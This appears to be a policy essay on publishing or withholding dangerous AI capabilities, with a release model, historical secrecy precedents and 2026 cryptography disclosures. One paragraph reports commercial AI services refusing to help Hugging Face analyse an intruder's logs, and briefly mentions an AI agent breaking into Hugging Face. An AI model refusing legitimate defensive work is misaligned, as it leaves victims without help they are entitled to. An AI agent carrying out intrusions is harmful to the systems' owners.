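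The most important variables are the rates at which sophisticated attackers and defenders obtain a substitute if the developer withholds the model. A rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years. Attackers can develop, steal or distill a substitute, get one through a reseller, or download a foreign model. A small hospital may have none of these options. The other variables include how useful the model is to each group, how much harm opportunists would do, the wider benefits of access, and a one-off penalty for releasing weights, since nobody can recall them.

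Commey's main result is that withholding a capability gives sophisticated attackers more time with it than defenders get if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. That advantage alone doesn't justify release, because release also equips opportunistic attackers. The simplest version of the model has at most one tipping point in how fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes, with controlled access better below that speed and release better above it.

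The result depends on strong assumptions. Commey treats the chance of finding a substitute as constant over time and independent between groups, and treats access as all or nothing. He also assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove any safeguards and that defenders who get the model early never leak it.

Commey chose the numbers for illustration. With his main set of values, giving defenders the AI model about 1.7 years early narrowly beats releasing the weights with safeguards, and both beat controlled access. He then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Release with safeguards won in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend on the range of values tested. Controlled access won 32.3% of the time when Commey widened the range and only 7.7% when he narrowed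 it. His model is therefore more useful for working out what to measure than for choosing a policy.

### A worked example

Suppose a university has used a federal grant to train a model that finds flaws in hospital software. The numbers here are invented. Each year, releasing the weights would let hospitals prevent 5 units of damage and bring 2 units of other benefits, but opportunists would do 2 units of damage. Being unable to take the weights back is a one-time loss of another 5 units, equivalent to 1 unit a year at a discount rate of 20%. Release is therefore worth 5 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 4 units a year, before counting sophisticated attackers.

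Sophisticated attackers with such a model would do 10 units of damage a year. Withholding it prevents that damage only until they find a substitute. In Commey's simplest version, the harm avoided, as a yearly average that gives later years less weight, is

10 × *r* / (*r* + *s*)

where *r* is the discount rate and *s* is the rate at which attackers find substitutes. If they need five years on average, *s* is 0.2 and withholding avoids 10 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 5 units a year. That is more than the 4 units it gives up, so the university should withhold the model. If attackers need only one year, *s* is 1 and withholding avoids just 1.7 units, so the university should release it.

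The last column of the table covers a compromise in which hospitals get the model a year before everyone else and take six months on average to protect themselves with it. It shows the chance that a hospital finishes before the year is up and before attackers have a substitute.

| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Harm avoided by withholding, per year | Benefit given up, per year | Better choice | Chance that a one-year head start works |
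|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7 | 4 | Withhold | 84% |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 4 | Withhold | 81% |
| 3 years 4 months | 4.0 | 4 | Tie | 78% |
| 1 year | 1.7 | 4 | Release | 63% |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 4 | Release | 33% |

In the last row, extending the head start would hardly help. Even an unlimited head start would work only a third of the time, because attackers usually find a substitute before the hospital has finished. If opportunists would do 7 units of damage a year instead of 2, release would be worse than withholding, however quickly the sophisticated attackers found a substitute.

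Nobody has measured how long secrecy delays attackers. The closest evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were matching closed ones at hacking tasks four to seven months after the closed models' release, down from six to ten months in 2025. This suggests that many secrets don't last long, but the delay varies a lot between abilities. For example, Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models at exploiting real software flaws in July 2026.

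### Three precedents

The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded his colleagues to keep nuclear research secret before any government told them to. A French group published its results on chain reactions in 1939 despite his request, but by 1940 American physicists were voluntarily withholding papers. According to a history of classification that Mark and Scher cite, the most important of these was probably one reporting that graphite absorbs few neutrons. This makes graphite an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, so they used heavy water instead and never had enough of it.

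Secrecy made sense here because few people knew the result, rivals had trouble reproducing it, and publishing it would not have helped anyone defend against an atomic bomb. But the German project had other problems, so the missing paper may not be why it failed. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

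The NSA was less successful with cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineers' professional association that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might break the arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own, and the Stanford researcher Martin Hellman presented his group's work anyway. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two inventions, including one from a University of Wisconsin professor, and withdrew them after protests. The NSA then settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it their papers before publication.

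The academics were publishing methods that now protect online banking and shopping, so suppressing those methods would have greatly harmed defenders. Suppression probably wouldn't have worked for long either. British government mathematicians had discovered the same basic methods several years earlier and kept them secret until 1997, but the Americans still found them independently.

Secrecy about attacks on ciphers lasted longer. In the 1970s IBM found a powerful way to attack ciphers like the one it was designing for a new federal standard. IBM strengthened its design and, at the NSA's request, didn't explain why. Academics published the method only around 1990. By then the standard had protected its users against the attack for over a decade, so keeping this knowledge from the public had done little to reduce their security.

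The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012 show how hard it is to withhold only the dangerous details. Two teams partly funded by NIH, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In December 2011, a federal advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. The board reversed its recommendation in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. The vote was unanimous for the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 for the Dutch one, and both soon appeared in full.

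The board had new information about the risks and benefits. Health officials tracking bird flu also needed to know which mutations to look for, and nobody had a workable system for giving the details to them alone. The review came very late, after the experiments were finished and the Dutch scientist had described his at a conference. American officials responded by requiring agencies to look for such risks in the research they were funding, without waiting for a manuscript.

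### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 AI companies faced similar decisions about cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement, according to qtonicquantum's newsletter *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*.

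On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which engineers are adopting because it should withstand future quantum computers. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), the company showed the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, before publishing them. The panel found that the new attack did not break the two main federal standards built on lattices, though it expected the attack to improve. Otto reports that the result only slightly weakens the mathematics behind those standards (*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, 2026).

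Anthropic had a strong case for publishing. The attack needs a quantum computer far better than any that exists, so criminals can't use it now, but standards designers can start work on it immediately. The panel's assessment also gave readers an informed second opinion on the first day.

Two days later the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Shao, 2026, *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*). It referred to recent discoveries affecting cryptography already in use but gave no details. Many people assumed it meant the lattice papers. Britain's cyber agency said on December 3 that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to those papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through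 classified channels.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new federal standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies named no algorithm and don't intend to publish their methods.

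Publishing these methods now would probably help attackers more than defenders. The new standards already offer a remedy because they rest on different mathematics, but installing them takes a long time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the problem is, do not expect to finish switching their own systems until the first half of 2027. Banks and hospitals will probably take longer. Spies can also record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a method, and no later update will protect those messages.

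The secret may not last, however. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other. They haven't said whether they found the same ones, but either way a third laboratory could find some too. The statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs." Staff at both companies and officials in at least two countries already know something about the discoveries. Other researchers can also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, much as they could from the missing physics papers in 1942, and that the new standards don't share the problem. The government had to accept that risk, because it could hardly have persuaded thousands of organisations to hurry without giving a reason.

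Partial disclosure also caused confusion. One official notice on December 2 called the discoveries "a significant threat", while another found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws...* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Outsiders also can't check the claim that the threat isn't immediate, or decide which of their systems to fix first.

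Secrecy is defensible here as a temporary measure. But the NSA has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and nobody outside the government can tell whether it is using the weaknesses while everyone else is switching. The government could make the secrecy easier to trust by letting an independent panel with security clearances examine the findings, as the outside experts did with the lattice papers, and by setting a date to reconsider publication.

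### Between publishing and withholding

Most findings don't require an all-or-nothing decision. The main compromises suit different problems, and different people would have to run them.

| Option | Best suited to | Who could run it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance warning | A flaw that a few known organisations can fix | The finder, or a clearinghouse if many organisations are affected | Useless if those warned can't act, and any of them could leak |
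| Staged release | A model that helps both defenders and attackers | The developer, with outside advice on who gets it first | Attackers may find a substitute before defenders are ready |
| Omitted detail | A paper whose conclusion is useful without the recipe | The researcher, with the journal or university | Other scientists can't fully repeat the work |
| Review before publication | A rare finding that could do severe harm | An expert panel set up by a funder or university | Slow, and open to abuse |

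Advance warning is complicated when a flaw affects thousands of organisations. Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse to handle such flaws, and six weeks later, in July 2026, the White House announced one called Gold Eagle. Commey notes that Gold Eagle has begun taking reports but that the announcement included no figures on how quickly the flaws are fixed.

Staged release has a longer record in AI. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly used the model to find and fix 271 flaws before the public release, about ten times as many as with the previous model.

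Landolt and colleagues analysed that release as a game played in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and wait for people to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. If both sides get a better model at the same time, attacks become more frequent because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. Giving defenders a 24-week head start with Mythos Preview made attacks in the game about a fifth less frequent.

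The 24 weeks shouldn't be taken literally. Landolt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by having one AI model play five different security experts. They also assumed that attackers could not get the new model, or an equivalent, during the head start. In the worked example, the head start usually works under that assumption but usually fails without it.

Omitting details hinders other scientists even when it works as intended. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested AI on software flaws that were not yet public. Its researchers told the software's makers privately and published anonymised results, but left out the targets, the instructions for attacks and the fixes. They acknowledge that this limits others' ability to rerun the experiments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes levels of disclosure that would reduce this problem.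 A researcher could share sensitive material with vetted scientists who want to repeat the work, or announce that the material exists, explain why it is secret and release it later. The bird-flu board had no such system.

Review before publication is the most intrusive option. Scher describes a version for an international ban on certain AI research, in which laboratories would register their plans with inspectors and submit their results before publishing. Software could do much of the checking, making the process faster than the ethics reviews medical researchers already go through. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research, and that it is hard to predict what a project will lead to.

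In the United States, such a system would have to be mostly voluntary, since Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory preclearance of new models and the Constitution limits government control of private papers. A funding agency could still offer its grant holders advice from a panel of specialists who understand both attack and defence. The panel would be most useful if it advised on risky projects from the start, answered within a few weeks and published its reasons when it could.

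Developers shouldn't make these decisions alone. Commey points out that a company selling access to a model profits from keeping the weights private, whether or not that improves security. Another company may profit from releasing its weights because customers then build on them, while other people are harmed by any misuse.

### Openness as a strategy

So far the main benefit of openness has been to defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. When its staff asked commercial AI services to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, the services refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own computers with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Commey cautions that this single case doesn't show how often such refusals happen. But it is awkward for American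 policy, because restrictions meant to stop attackers hindered a victim, which then turned to a model from a rival country.

Supporters of openness also argue that the country whose models everyone builds on will have more influence over science and industry. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied how Chinese developers responded to American limits on chips and other technology in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often programmers made their own copies of open projects related to language models, usually to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. After the chip controls of 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

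Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese scientists now use Chinese open models at roughly similar rates. American patents rarely mention these models, but company researchers do in their papers, so businesses may be using them more than they disclose in patents.

The study is weaker evidence that American restrictions caused China's openness. China's government was promoting open-source software before the chip controls, and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to release their models. The timing fits a reaction to American policy, but AI was changing in other ways at the same time. The findings also complicate the case for American openness, since Chinese developers make extensive use of American open models too, and releasing a model can therefore help a competitor even as it increases American influence.

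The Energy Department has nevertheless begun its own effort, the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which Jin and colleagues cite as a sign of growing official interest in open-weight models for scientific research. The case for releasing a model that predicts the weather or the properties of battery materials is strong, because thousands of scientists could use it and an attacker would gain little. Releasing a model trained to design explosives or find flaws in power stations would be riskier. The department could share such a model with vetted users first, and release it publicly only if defenders had used the time to protect themselves or attackers had obtained something just as good.
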